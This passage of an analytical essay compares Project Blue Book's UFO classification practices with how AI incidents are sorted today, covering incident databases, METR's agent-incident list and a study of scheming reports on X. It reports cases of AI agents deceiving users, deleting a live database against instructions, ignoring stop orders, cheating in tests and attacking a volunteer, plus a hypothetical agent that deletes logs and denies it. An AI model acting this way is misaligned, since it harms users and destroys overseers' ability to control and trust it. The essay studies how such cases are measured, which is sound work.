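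Hartmann was careful to claim only that misperception *could* account for the unidentified cases, not that it did. The result also cuts against some of Blue Book's explanations. If witnesses are this unreliable about size, distance and shape, then an evaluator who decided on "balloon" because the description sounded like one was relying on the same poor evidence. A match with a flight plan or a balloon's release record is much safer, since it depends mostly on the time and direction. (A group that sorts AI incident reports could run a similar test on purpose, by slipping in reports of events whose cause it already knows. This is an inference from Zond IV, not an established practice.)

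### Two disputed closures

Two of Blue Book's later cases show how its evaluators could make mistakes. In early August 1965, police officers and many other people in Oklahoma and neighbouring states reported coloured lights in the night sky. The Air Force attributed the sightings to Jupiter and the stars Rigel, Capella, Betelgeuse and Aldebaran. Robert Riser, who directed a planetarium in Oklahoma City, objected that the planet and stars were on the other side of the Earth at the time.

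Riser was right about the evening sightings. In early August, none of those objects rises over Oklahoma until around midnight or later. An evaluator could have learned this from an astronomical almanac in a few minutes, and checking one had been part of the procedure in Battelle's study. The Air Force's type of explanation was plausible, since people do mistake stars for UFOs, but it hadn't shown that these objects were in the sky at the time.

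The Portage County case is harder to judge. Before dawn on 17 April 1966, two sheriff's deputies in Ohio, Dale Spaur and Wilbur Neff, chased a bright object for about 85 miles into Pennsylvania, and police officers along the way saw it too. Major Hector Quintanilla, who then ran Blue Book, decided that they had seen a satellite and then Venus. Spaur rejected this, saying the object had come close enough to light up the ground around him.

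Unlike the Oklahoma stars, Venus was in the sky that morning, and it was very bright. A planet also seems to keep pace with a moving car, because it is too far away for its direction to change much. After Zond IV, Spaur's description of a nearby, illuminated craft shouldn't be treated as decisive. But Quintanilla's explanation needed two unrelated objects, one after the other, and he had to set aside much of what the deputies said. Hartmann advised that an explanation becomes less credible with each assumption added to save it. By Battelle's grades, the Venus explanation could fairly have been labeled "doubtful" but not "certain".

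Without the star explanation, the Oklahoma sightings would be classified as "unknown" or "insufficient information", depending on what else was in the files. A wrong explanation closes a case that somebody might have solved and gives the public a good reason to distrust the other closures.

### What later programmes found

France has run a similar programme for decades. Witnesses report to the Gendarmerie, a national police force, and a unit of the French space agency called GEIPAN investigates. It puts each case into one of four classes. Laurent, Thomas-Agnan and Vaillant (2015), in *Spatial Point Pattern Analysis of the Unidentified Aerial Phenomena in France*, counted 1,969 cases from mainland France between 1951 and 2013:

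- **A**, explained unambiguously: 237 cases (12%)
- **B**, probably identified: 581 cases (29.5%)
- **C**, impossible to identify for lack of data: 770 cases (39%)
- **D**, still unidentified after investigation: 381 cases (19.5%)

This scale is less misleading than Blue Book's published totals because its figures make clear that most of the explanations are only probable.

The D share fell from 22% for sightings in the 1970s and 25% in the 1990s to 8% in the 2000s and 3% (4 of 159 cases) from 2010 to 2013. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to older cases having less complete information. That can't fully explain it, because under GEIPAN's definitions a case with too little information should be a C. Perhaps investigators in earlier decades gave a D to strange but poorly documented cases that their successors would have classified as C.

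In the United States, the All-Domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) now does Blue Book's job. Its newest figures are in the *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, published in July 2026 with data up to 30 May 2025. ("Unidentified anomalous phenomena", or UAP, is the official modern term for UFOs.) AARO received 319 reports. It resolved 114, all as ordinary objects, and was waiting to close three more. It moved 191 to an "active archive" for cases with too little data, and sent nine for further analysis. These add up to 317, and the difference may be due to two pairs of duplicate files that AARO merged.

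The results were similar the year before. According to *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files since May* (Brown, 2026), AARO received 757 reports, archived 444 for lack of data, resolved 49 and recommended 243 for closure. That leaves 21 reports in none of these categories.

| Programme | Cases | Explained | Too little data | Unexplained | Unexplained, as a share of cases with enough data |
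|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special Report No. 14, 1947–1952 | 2,199 | 69% | 11% | 20% | 22% |
| GEIPAN, 1951–2013 | 1,969 | 42% | 39% | 19% | 32% |
| AARO, year to June 2024 | 757 | 39% | 59% | 3% | 7% |
| AARO, year to May 2025 | 319 | 37% | 60% | 3% | 7% |

(AARO's "explained" cases include those awaiting closure, and its "unexplained" ones are still under analysis, so some of them may yet turn out to be ordinary.)

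On these figures, AARO leaves a far smaller share of cases unexplained than Battelle did, but it also explains a smaller share, because more of its cases have too little data. Battelle's evaluators could call a sighting unknown because of the manoeuvres a witness described. AARO received some narratives that suggested performance beyond any known technology, but they came without technical data, and AARO treats them as a possible threat only "if validated". It keeps reports without enough data to judge an object's performance in its active archive. A strange story that Battelle would have called unknown can therefore end up in that archive, so Battelle's 20% and AARO's 3% don't measure the same thing.

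AARO's explanations also depended heavily on the tools it had. When its director, Kosloski (2024), presented the office's closed cases to a Senate subcommittee, AARO had attributed 75% to balloons, 16% to drones and only 1% to satellites. AARO then acquired software that models how sunlight glints off satellites, and used it to resolve 238 cases, almost two-thirds of the 370 it closed in the following reporting year. At least 124 of the 238 came from earlier years. If AARO is right, the objects in those older cases were satellites, and the cases had stayed open because nobody could check. An error in the software could also affect hundreds of cases, so an independent review of a sample would be worthwhile.

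Better analysis can't do much for a report that lacks the time or direction. Forty researchers and officials discussed this problem at AARO's *2025 UAP Workshop*. They recommended that forms ask what the witness perceived, such as the object's angular size, and how the witness made any estimate of distance or speed. Blue Book's consultants had reached some of the same conclusions in 1952.

By February 2026 AARO had more than 2,000 cases, of which about 1,000 lacked enough data to analyse, according to a Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Hegseth doubles-down on Trump’s UAP disclosure promise as AARO’s caseload exceeds 2,000* (2026). In the Pentagon's public archive of UAP files, "unresolved" means that the government can't make a definitive determination about a case, which Brown notes can happen simply because data is lacking.

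## Why did the unidentified share fall from about a fifth to under one percent?

Project Blue Book's unidentified share was about 20% in 1952. It never went below 1% in any year up to 1965, according to the Air Force's yearly table in the House Committee on Armed Services' hearing record. Popular histories often say the share fell from 20% or more in Ruppelt's time to 0.4% by the end of 1956, but the table doesn't support the 0.4% figure.

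| Year | Sightings | Unidentified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 1,501 | 303 | 20.2% |
| 1953 | 509 | 42 | 8.3% |
| 1954 | 487 | 46 | 9.4% |
| 1955 | 545 | 24 | 4.4% |
| 1956 | 670 | 14 | 2.1% |
| 1957 | 1,006 | 14 | 1.4% |

The Air Force attributed the fall to better investigation, while its critics blame a campaign to explain sightings away. Both probably contributed, but the Air Force's figures suggest that much of the fall came from changes in how people labelled cases.

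### A change of source in 1953

More than half of the fall happened between 1952 and 1953, when the source of the figures also changed. The table's source for 1949 and 1952 is "Blue book, page 108", which seems to mean the tables at the back of *Special Report No. 14*. Its source for every other year up to 1965 is case files. So the 1952 figure probably came from Battelle's evaluators, while the 1953 figure came from Blue Book's own files.

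This makes a large difference in the earlier years. For 1947, 1948, 1950 and 1951, Battelle's team left 109 of 512 objects unknown, or about 21%. The case files for the same years list 68 of 657 sightings as unidentified, or about 10%.

The larger number of sightings in the case files can't fully explain the lower share, because the files also contain fewer unidentified cases. If the two sources counted in the same way, at least 41 objects that Battelle's team called unknown are not listed as unidentified in the files. Somebody may have explained them later, or the Blue Book office may have used a different standard. Either way, the unidentified share for those years halved after the sightings had taken place.

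Based on the case files alone, the unidentified share was around 10% before 1952 and 8% to 9% in 1953 and 1954. The apparent sharp drop in 1953 may therefore be mostly due to differences between two sets of evaluators.

The Air Technical Intelligence Center wrote that it had evaluated the 1953 and 1954 reports "on the same basis" as the earlier ones. It didn't say whether four people still met to discuss every possible unknown, a practice that would have been hard to continue in an office that had shrunk to three people by the summer of 1953. Nor did it say whether a case still became "unknown" when evaluators couldn't agree. Air Force papers of uncertain date in UFO Scans, an online archive of declassified documents, contain a much stricter test. Disagreement among the evaluators would no longer have been enough, because a case was "unsolved" only after investigators had tried every suggested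 hypothesis and a large percentage of the data still didn't fit.

### The Robertson Panel

The fall from about 9% to 2% is harder to explain by a change of source. It followed several changes in how the Air Force handled UFOs, the first of which began with the CIA. During the wave of sightings in 1952, people saw lights over Washington, D.C., while radar operators tracked unexplained objects there. A CIA memorandum from the period recommended watching for signs that the Soviet Union was exploiting flying saucers or the American public's state of mind about them.

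The agency then convened the Robertson Panel, a group of scientists chaired by the physicist H. P. Robertson. They first met on 14 January 1953 and spent about 12 hours reviewing six years of reports. They concluded that most sightings had ordinary causes and that investigators could probably explain the rest, but that doing so wasn't worth the effort.

The panel worried mainly that weak reports would clog intelligence channels. An air defence officer handling hundreds of reports of Venus might miss the one report of a Soviet bomber. The panel recommended that the Air Force play the subject down and use the mass media to reduce public interest, and it suggested Walt Disney Productions as a possible partner.

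This was a reasonable concern, and anyone who runs a triage system has to think about it. But the panel's remedy was to have fewer reports come in, which is different from leaving fewer of them unidentified. The remedy doesn't seem to have worked for long either, since the Air Force logged about twice as many sightings in 1957 as in 1953. What the panel probably did do was give the Air Force a reason to dislike open cases, because each one kept public interest alive. (That is an inference from the panel's advice, and no order from 1953 spells it out.)

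### Regulation 200-2

Air Force Regulation 200-2, which set the rules for reporting UFOs, seems to date from 26 August 1953. Many accounts put it in February 1953, as an immediate response to the panel. But the Air Force's *Intelligence* (1954) is the version of 12 August 1954, and according to its library record, it replaced the version of 26 August 1953, including a change from that November. Before the regulation, bases worked under the Air Force's *Unidentified Flying Objects Reporting* (1952), a letter of 29 April 1952 that let them deal directly with the Air Technical Intelligence Center. The regulation therefore came seven months after the panel, and two-thirds of the way through a year in which the unidentified share was already low.

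The regulation let an air base discuss a sighting with reporters if investigators had identified it as something familiar. Otherwise, the base could say only that the Center was analysing the data, so the public heard about the solved cases and very little about the others. This rule didn't change the count, but it gave officers dealing with reporters a reason to want an identification quickly.

The regulation's best-known instruction is to reduce unidentified cases to a minimum. Some accounts place it in the August 1954 version, but it also appears in a revision made under Captain George Gregory, who took over Blue Book in 1956. The unidentified share was already below 5% by then, so if the instruction first appeared in Gregory's revision, it can't have caused most of the fall. A later Air Force regulation, which the website Project 1947 reproduces, stated that "the elimination of all unidentifieds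 is improbable" because the evidence depended so much on witnesses' impressions.

An investigator ordered to reduce unidentified cases can telephone witnesses again or accept weaker evidence that an object was a balloon. Either can lower the year-end count, so the count alone doesn't show which the investigator did.

### Fewer staff and a new squadron

Ruppelt had more than ten people at Blue Book when he left for a temporary assignment in February 1953. When he came back a few months later, there were two. He left for good in August, and a non-commissioned officer temporarily replaced him. The All-Domain Anomaly Resolution Office later found that irregular staffing had hampered most of the American programmes.

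Losing staff should have left more cases unsolved. It could have lowered the unidentified share only if the remaining evaluators accepted quick answers or put more cases under "insufficient data".

Ruppelt had suggested that another unit, the 4602d Air Intelligence Service Squadron, take over some of the work. The squadron was part of Air Defense Command and had teams around the country. The August 1954 regulation gave it all field investigations, and the squadron issued its own instructions that November.

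The squadron's surviving papers suggest that it did not siphon off the most important cases and leave Blue Book with the trivial ones, as some historians say. If it had, and nobody then counted those cases, the unidentified share would have fallen even if no more cases were explained. CUFON's *4602d AISS Unit History Sampler*, a collection of the papers, lists the squadron's headquarters as the office of record for all UFO reports, including the trivial ones. The Air Technical Intelligence Center also wrote that it received all the squadron's information and made the final evaluation. These papers describe what was supposed to happen, so they can't rule out exceptions, but the siphoning theory needs better evidence.

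### The 3% claim

On 25 October 1955 the Defense Department announced the release of *Special Report No. 14*. According to the press announcement, reproduced in *The Fifth Horseman of the Apocalypse* (Gross, 1993), only 3% of recent sightings remained unknown. Secretary of the Air Force Donald Quarles added that even these would probably have had an ordinary explanation if the observations had been more complete.

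The 3% figure was accurate, but it covered 131 reports received between 1 January and 5 May 1955, while the study's cases stopped at the end of 1952. It represented about four cases, and three more unidentified ones would have pushed it above 5%. About a fifth of the study's own cases were unidentified.

The Center had put the recent figures in the summary at the front of the study, so it was easy to confuse them with the study's own results. Time's *Saucer Blue Book* described a study of 4,965 sightings, which is the total number of reports up to May 1955. The magazine printed the 9% figure for 1953 and 1954 and the 3% figure for early 1955, but left out the result for the cases the team had analysed.

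Quarles's second point has a deeper problem, because a report that needed more facts belonged under "insufficient data." Secretary of the Air Force Harold Brown argued something similar to Congress in 1966, attributing the 646 unidentified cases partly to inadequate information. The Air Force evaluated cases as "unidentified" when they defied explanation, but in public it used the word for cases that lacked data.

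### Gregory's reclassification

Gregory became head of Blue Book in 1956. Later histories, many of them by critics of the Air Force, describe how he upgraded explanations, so that a "possible" comet became a "probable" one and a "probable" comet became a comet. If a witness described something like a balloon, the office usually called it a balloon without further research.

The upgrades alone wouldn't have changed the unidentified share much, because Blue Book already counted a doubtful balloon as a balloon. They mainly hid how weak the explanations were. Accepting a resemblance as an identification reduces the unidentified count, because it turns a case that might have stayed open into a "possible". Together, the two practices could turn "looks a bit like a balloon" into "balloon" without anyone finding a record of a balloon release.

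It's hard to say how often this happened, because the yearly tables combine all the explained cases and so don't show upgrades. The best independent evidence comes from the Scientific Advisory Board committee that reviewed Blue Book in February 1966. Its agenda allowed about an hour and a half for selected case histories, and it concentrated on unidentified ones, but it still found some "identified" cases in which the evidence was "too meager or too indefinite" for that label. Because the review took place eight years after Gregory left, it shows that the files contained weak identifications but not who made them.

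Hynek, Blue Book's astronomer, described the underlying habit to Congress two months later. He said the office started by assuming that every sighting had a conventional explanation, and he thought this had worked very well. But in the really puzzling cases, he said, they had tended to assume that a longer investigation would have identified the object, or that there had been nothing to the sighting in the first place. Under this reasoning, no report could count as evidence against the starting assumption.

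### How much was real improvement?

Some of the improvement was probably real. The Center expected the share to fall as reporting got better, and thought the key was sending trained people to the scene quickly. If an investigator arrives the next day, the witness can still point to where the light was, and airport staff still remember which planes were late. The All-Domain Anomaly Resolution Office has also found that it is more likely to resolve a case when it has more good information about it.

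The Center wrote that better procedures would reduce both the unexplained cases and those with insufficient information. Both shares did fall at first. In the early months of 1955, 3% of cases were unexplained and 7% had insufficient information, down from 9% and 17% in the previous two years.

But this didn't last. The table in the hearing record shows 95 cases with insufficient data for all of 1955 and 132 for 1956.

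| Year | Unidentified | Insufficient data | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 8.3% | 15.5% | 23.8% |
| 1955 | 4.4% | 17.4% | 21.8% |
| 1956 | 2.1% | 19.7% | 21.8% |

Between 1953 and 1956 the unidentified share fell by about six percentage points, while the share with insufficient data rose by about four. The Air Force explained 76% of its cases in 1953 and 78% in 1956, counting any weak identifications. So most of the second fall, like the first, looks like a change in how cases were labeled.

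The reclassification wasn't necessarily dishonest. Some of the cases that moved may have belonged under "insufficient data" all along, and the growing number of reports could have been more than the investigators could handle. But the public heard that unexplained sightings were disappearing, when the proportion the Air Force couldn't explain had hardly changed.

### Checks that would have settled it

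The most direct check is to have new evaluators look at old cases without knowing the original labels. Suppose the unidentified share has fallen from 20% to 5%. Someone draws 100 reports at random from before the fall and 100 from after it, removes the verdicts, and mixes them together. If the new evaluators leave about 20 of the early reports and 5 of the later ones unidentified, the reports or the follow-up really did get better. If they leave 12 of each, the standard moved. It doesn't matter much whether the new evaluators are strict or lenient, because they apply the same standard to both groups. (They will need the date of each sighting to consult an almanac, so they can't be blind to the period, only to the verdict.)

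Enthusiasts have re-examined many of Blue Book's cases, but not with the original labels hidden. SUNlite, a sceptical UFO magazine, runs a series on the 701 unidentified cases and has attributed a June 1961 sighting from an Air Force station in Japan to a satellite. That may well be right, but the author knew the case was labelled unidentified and set out to replace that label. A fair test would also include cases that Blue Book had identified as balloons.

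A log of label changes would take less work. Each entry needs the old label, the new one, the date, the person responsible and any new evidence. The log would then show whether a case went from "possible" to "probable" because somebody found a balloon's track, or was relabeled without new evidence.

Blue Book's record cards had some of this information. The cards from 1955 that Gross reproduces have separate boxes for "was", "probably" and "possibly" a balloon, an aircraft or an astronomical object. On one, from Utah, the evaluator had checked balloon tracks, found one over the area and concluded that the object was probably a balloon. On another, from Tarrytown, New York, he suggested a searchlight because the description sounded like one. Both cards carry a note that there is no case in the file, so a later reader can't check how anyone reached these conclusions.

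The third check is to publish a separate count for each grade of confidence, as the French programme does. An upgrade then appears as a fall in "possible" and a rise in "certain", and readers can ask what caused it. Sparks (2020), in *BB UNKs Catalog*, argues that sorting cases into possible, probable and certain can slow an investigation, and that any case without a certain identification should go under "insufficient data". His rule would have stopped Gregory's upgrades. But it groups a likely balloon with a report that has no date, which loses information the evaluators had. A short list of grades, each requiring a stated kind of evidence, seems like a better compromise.

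### When the open cases become the score

The same problem could arise with AI incidents, though this is an inference from Blue Book, whose record can't show whether any AI company or database has it. Suppose a company judges its safety team by how few incidents are still open at the end of each quarter. An AI agent deletes a set of logs and then tells its user that the logs never existed. One engineer writes that the agent possibly misread an instruction. Nobody can reproduce the behaviour, but because the quarter is ending, the team changes "possibly" to "probably" and closes the case. The team's score improves even though it has learned nothing more about the agent.

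The unidentified share can fall without anyone lying. Each step is a small judgement that a reasonable person could defend, and the ordinary explanation will be correct for most incidents. The harm comes from misclassifying the cases the team most needed to keep. If an AI system did deceive its user, the evidence may look like an ordinary error with some details that don't fit, and a target for closures rewards people for ignoring those details.

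If a team had a target for "unexplained" cases alone, it would just move them to "insufficient information", as seems to have happened at Blue Book. Counting the two categories together would prevent this, though the team could still close cases on weak explanations. It would be better to judge the team partly on the share of its closures that hold up in a blind second review. That share improves only if the explanations improve or the team becomes more willing to leave cases open.

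## How are AI incident reports sorted now?

Most public systems for sorting AI incidents are used to decide whether an event belongs in a collection, what kind of harm it did and how serious the harm was. Few are used to determine what caused the event, although that was nearly all of Blue Book's work. The closest AI counterpart to Blue Book is a 2026 study of posts on the social network X, in which a language model classified each post as showing an AI system either scheming or just making a mistake.

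### Sorting the news

At the AI Incident Database, people do most of the sorting. An editor decides whether to accept each submitted report and whether it describes an incident already in the database. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot in New Jersey that punctured a can of bear repellent. One news story led with 54 workers needing treatment and another with 24 going to hospital, and an editor had to recognise that both described the same accident. The copy of the database used in that paper held 3,805 reports of 815 incidents, or almost five reports per incident. By September 2026, the database's numbering had reached incident 1697 and report 7977.

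Linking reports by hand is slow, and two editors may link the same report differently. Russo and colleagues built a tool that compares a new report with every existing incident and ranks the most likely matches. An editor then makes the final choice. The tool's rankings improved by 15 to 25 percentage points when it used the full description as well as the title.

The editors also choose where to look, which affects the counts much more. They added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Many came from Kosovo because Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and then worked backwards through the local press (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Atherton grouped 27 of the 148 incidents under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence, and only 11 under agents and cybersecurity,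 where a scheming system would be most likely to appear.

Most of the titles include "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly". Readers can't tell from these words whether anyone knows the cause, because "reportedly" can introduce either a routine scam or an AI agent that did something nobody can explain.

The OECD's monitor uses a series of language models instead of editors. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, of which about 1,000 involve AI. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small model discards the events that seem irrelevant and a larger one labels the rest. The models then label each article about an event separately, and the event takes the most common label. If two of its three articles get the label "hazard", so does the event, even if the larger model first labeled it an incident.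 Finally, another model compares the event with the ten most similar entries to determine whether they belong together.

Battelle's evaluators settled disagreements by discussion. The OECD's monitor instead counts articles, so a mistake copied by three newspapers could prevail over a correct report in one. The monitor may also count a long-running case more than once, because articles published more than four days after the event are likely to become a separate entry.

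By early October 2026 the OECD had about 18,100 incidents and hazards on file. Its models label what an article claims without checking whether it is true. One account of job losses was labelled an incident because it described actual harm, even though the model's output described the account as "unverified and anonymous". The OECD entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers more than 300 reported cases of AI systems lying, ignoring instructions or escaping their users' control. The monitor counts them as one incident because they appeared in the same news story.

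### Grading the harm

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by type of risk, severity of harm, cause and risk level under the European Union's AI Act. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the tool rates severity separately, using only a structured list of the harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. The tool also gives each incident a confidence rating based on whether the reports contain enough information. In early spot checks, about a fifth of the incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human evaluator's.

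MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents, using the same instructions as the models and no outside information. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a single set of answers, which the team compared with those of eight models.

For the scales with an order, such as severity, the team used a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

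$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

*O* is the number of cases that one rater scored *i* and the other scored *j*, and *E* is the number expected if each rater had assigned the same mix of scores at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Because the gap between scores is squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

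The two reviewers' agreement score was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the AI Act's risk levels. Several models matched or beat the human score on severity, but that score was low. On the risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the team rewrote the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model matched or beat the human baseline on all five of the tracker's classifications.

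However, the team used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions and to test them, so the final result is probably too favourable. MIT plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing. For now, the pilot suggests that a good model disagrees with experts about as often as they disagree with each other. It can't show whether the model or the experts are right about what happened, because they all read the same reports.

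### Collections of agent failures

An AI agent is a system that acts through tools, for example by editing files or sending email, instead of only answering questions. Two newer collections focus on agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the older incident databases, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026.

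Each record needs a source the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation showing that the event happened. Another 52 leads failed this test, so the team kept them in a separate "quarantine" and out of the statistics. Battelle's team also left out its rejected reports, but much less visibly.

The Agent Incident Registry also separates actual harm from a demonstration that harm is possible. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything, and the registry records this as actual harm. If researchers show that an attack on an agent would work but nobody is harmed, the registry records a demonstrated capability. Actual harm appears in 184 of the 487 records (38%), but in only five of the 285 that came from researchers' demonstrations or responsible disclosures of weaknesses. The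 38% therefore depends mostly on how many researchers' findings the team included, and it isn't a failure rate for agents.

A second person checked every label but could see the first person's answers. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't an independent test, and they give no agreement score. Battelle's conference was stricter on this point. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

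METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, keeps a much smaller list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 21 from safety reports by Anthropic, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR had found more than 100 successful cheating attempts in its tests and chose the ones that looked most interesting in a quick review. The list therefore shows what agents have done, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do it.

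METR (2026) grades each case on two scales. *Overreach* is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and *deception* is the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. A language model then ranks the cases within each tier. Twenty-five of the 44 cases involve both overreach and deception, and five include deception that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

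The two scales separate behaviors that a single score would combine. One agent might take access it shouldn't have and openly report it, while another might do only what its user asked but lie about the result. The word "knowingly" is a problem, though, because an agent that misread its instructions may have gone far beyond them without knowing. METR limits its list to clear cases, but warns that many public accounts contain too little information to interpret easily.

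### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The study closest to Blue Book started with a much larger and messier set of reports. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They looked for scheming and for "scheming-related" behaviour, which is covert or misaligned but not necessarily both. An agent that openly ignores an order can therefore count.

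| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed the screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Unique incidents | 698 | 78% |

To match the search, a post had to mention AI and include either an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. It also needed a word associated with scheming, such as "sabotage" or "lie", or one expressing alarm, such as "yikes" or "terrifying". The team used more than 1,000 search terms and expected most results to be irrelevant.

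A cheap, fast language model then screened the posts. The team instructed it to include borderline cases and "when in doubt, rate it higher". This was sensible for a first pass, because a better model would later check the posts it passed. No later step could recover a post it wrongly rejected, though, and the team's published agreement test covers only the later scoring.

Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts, extracted the text from any screenshots and scored each post for scheming. It also scored them for harm and novelty, but those scores didn't affect the count. The table below summarizes the team's scoring rules and shows how many unique incidents received each score.

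| Score | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant, a joke or an advertisement | Not counted |
| 1 | Clearly an ordinary error, a misunderstanding or misuse by the user | Not counted |
| 2 | A claim without evidence | Not counted |
| 3 | Some evidence, but an ordinary explanation is at least as plausible | Not counted |
| 4 | Unusual behaviour with some evidence, but the evidence is incomplete, the context is unclear or an ordinary explanation is still plausible | Not counted |
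| 5 | Clear evidence, and an ordinary explanation is less plausible, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is doubtful | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
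| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

Almost three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, the lowest score that counted. A minimum of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a minimum of 7 would have left 30. The only incident that scored 8 involved an agent that published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

A score of 5 requires the scheming-related explanation to be more plausible than the ordinary one, which is close to Battelle's "doubtful" grade. Battelle's team used that standard to accept ordinary explanations such as balloons, whereas Shaffer Shane and colleagues use it to accept the more worrying explanation. A low threshold is reasonable for a system looking for early warnings, but the headline figure of 698 would be easier to interpret if it always appeared with the breakdown by score.

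The score also mixes the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour. A post can get a 5 because the screenshot is incomplete, or because the screenshot is excellent but the agent did something trivial. Battelle's cards had separate codes for the reliability of the report and the identification of the object, so a later reader could tell an unreliable report from a reliable report of something ordinary. METR's pair of scales wouldn't solve this problem, since neither measures the quality of the evidence.

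### Fakes and ordinary mistakes

Shaffer Shane and colleagues considered four ways a post could mislead them. Someone might have faked the screenshot, exaggerated what happened, mistaken an ordinary error for scheming, or presented the result of an experiment as normal use. They told the model to mark down posts with signs of any of these. It also had to mark down jokes, scams, advertising, and conversations in which the user had deliberately provoked the behaviour or was role-playing with the AI about consciousness.

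The model also had to ignore the user's alarm and score only the AI's behaviour. This is a good defence against the "excitedness effect" that Hartmann found among the Zond IV witnesses. However, the search had already favoured alarmed users by looking for words like "yikes". It might have missed someone who calmly described an agent's lie in unusual terms.

The check for fakes is weaker. A shared link leads to the conversation on the chatbot company's own website, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues say nobody can doctor it. A screenshot is easy to alter, and the model can judge only whether it looks plausible. The team researched the background of some cases but didn't routinely contact the posters. They acknowledge that some fakes may remain and suggest contacting the poster when more certainty is needed.

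The count also includes ordinary mistakes. In one incident, Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted everything on a user's drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that it had "misinterpreted a user's instruction" to clear a cache. If so, this was an ordinary mistake and should have scored below 5. They also say that the most severe harms in their collection are hard to verify as strategic scheming, and that limited ability may explain some of them better.

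### Counting each incident once

The 895 posts included many accounts of the same events. To find the duplicates, the team first grouped posts with similarly worded summaries, which left 809 groups. It then merged groups that fell within 60 days of each other, mentioned the same product and type of action (such as "Claude" and "deleted data"), and had at least a little wording in common. This left 690 groups.

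Most of the reduction came from a single story. An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source tool, had tried to clear a Meta researcher's inbox and ignored orders to stop. The incident accounted for 112 of the posts, and merging them removed 111 of the 197 duplicates. (The AI Incident Database has the same event as incident 1542. It happened in February 2026 and entered the database at some point between May and July.)

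Merging by product and action can also join unrelated events. If the first event is within 60 days of the second, and the second is within 60 days of the third, all three can be grouped even though the first and last are months apart. The team therefore reviewed every group of three or more posts. It found that six reports of Claude deleting data came from six different users, and split them up. The team calls this review "manual", but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it.

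The review seems to have made at least one mistake in the other direction. It counted five posts about Replit as five incidents. By the team's descriptions, the second was a round-up of failures by several agents, the third was a later report of the database deletion in the first, and the fifth was a follow-up to the fourth. That suggests two incidents, or perhaps three. The deletion also appears to be the one Kumar and colleagues date to July 2025, three months before the study period began.

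A few extra incidents hardly change a total of 698, but the Replit posts show why it matters to record the date of the event as well as the date of the post, as Blue Book's questionnaires did. Old stories can keep returning to social media, and a system that goes by the date of the post will count them as new.

### How well the model agreed with people

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. The team had chosen the posts to include examples of each kind of behaviour and some posts that showed no scheming. The final human score was the average of the two ratings. If the ratings were more than two points apart, the experts discussed the post until their scores were closer. Nine language models then scored every post three times.

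The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70 on the same kappa statistic that MIT used. Of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' combined score, at 0.77. Four models had what researchers conventionally call "substantial" agreement, four had "moderate" agreement and one had only "fair" agreement.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that Opus 4.6 "exceeded human-human agreement", but the comparison favours the model because it was scored against the average of two experts' ratings. An average contains less random error than either rating alone, so it is easier to agree with. By a rough calculation that assumes the experts' errors were independent, a third expert as good as the other two would have scored about 0.76 against their average. The model scored 0.77, so it did about as well as another expert would have, which is still impressive for a system that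 can read 183,420 posts.

Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent of the nine when it scored the same post again. Consistency helps when comparing one month with another, but a consistent model can still make the same mistake every time. The team tried averaging two models, but no pair did better than Opus 4.6 alone. So in the main study only one model scored each post, whereas at least two people looked at every Battelle case.

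The team also deliberately included many good examples among the 52 test posts, whereas only about one in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more. The agreement scores therefore can't show how many ordinary posts the model wrongly accepted during screening.

### Two opposite defaults

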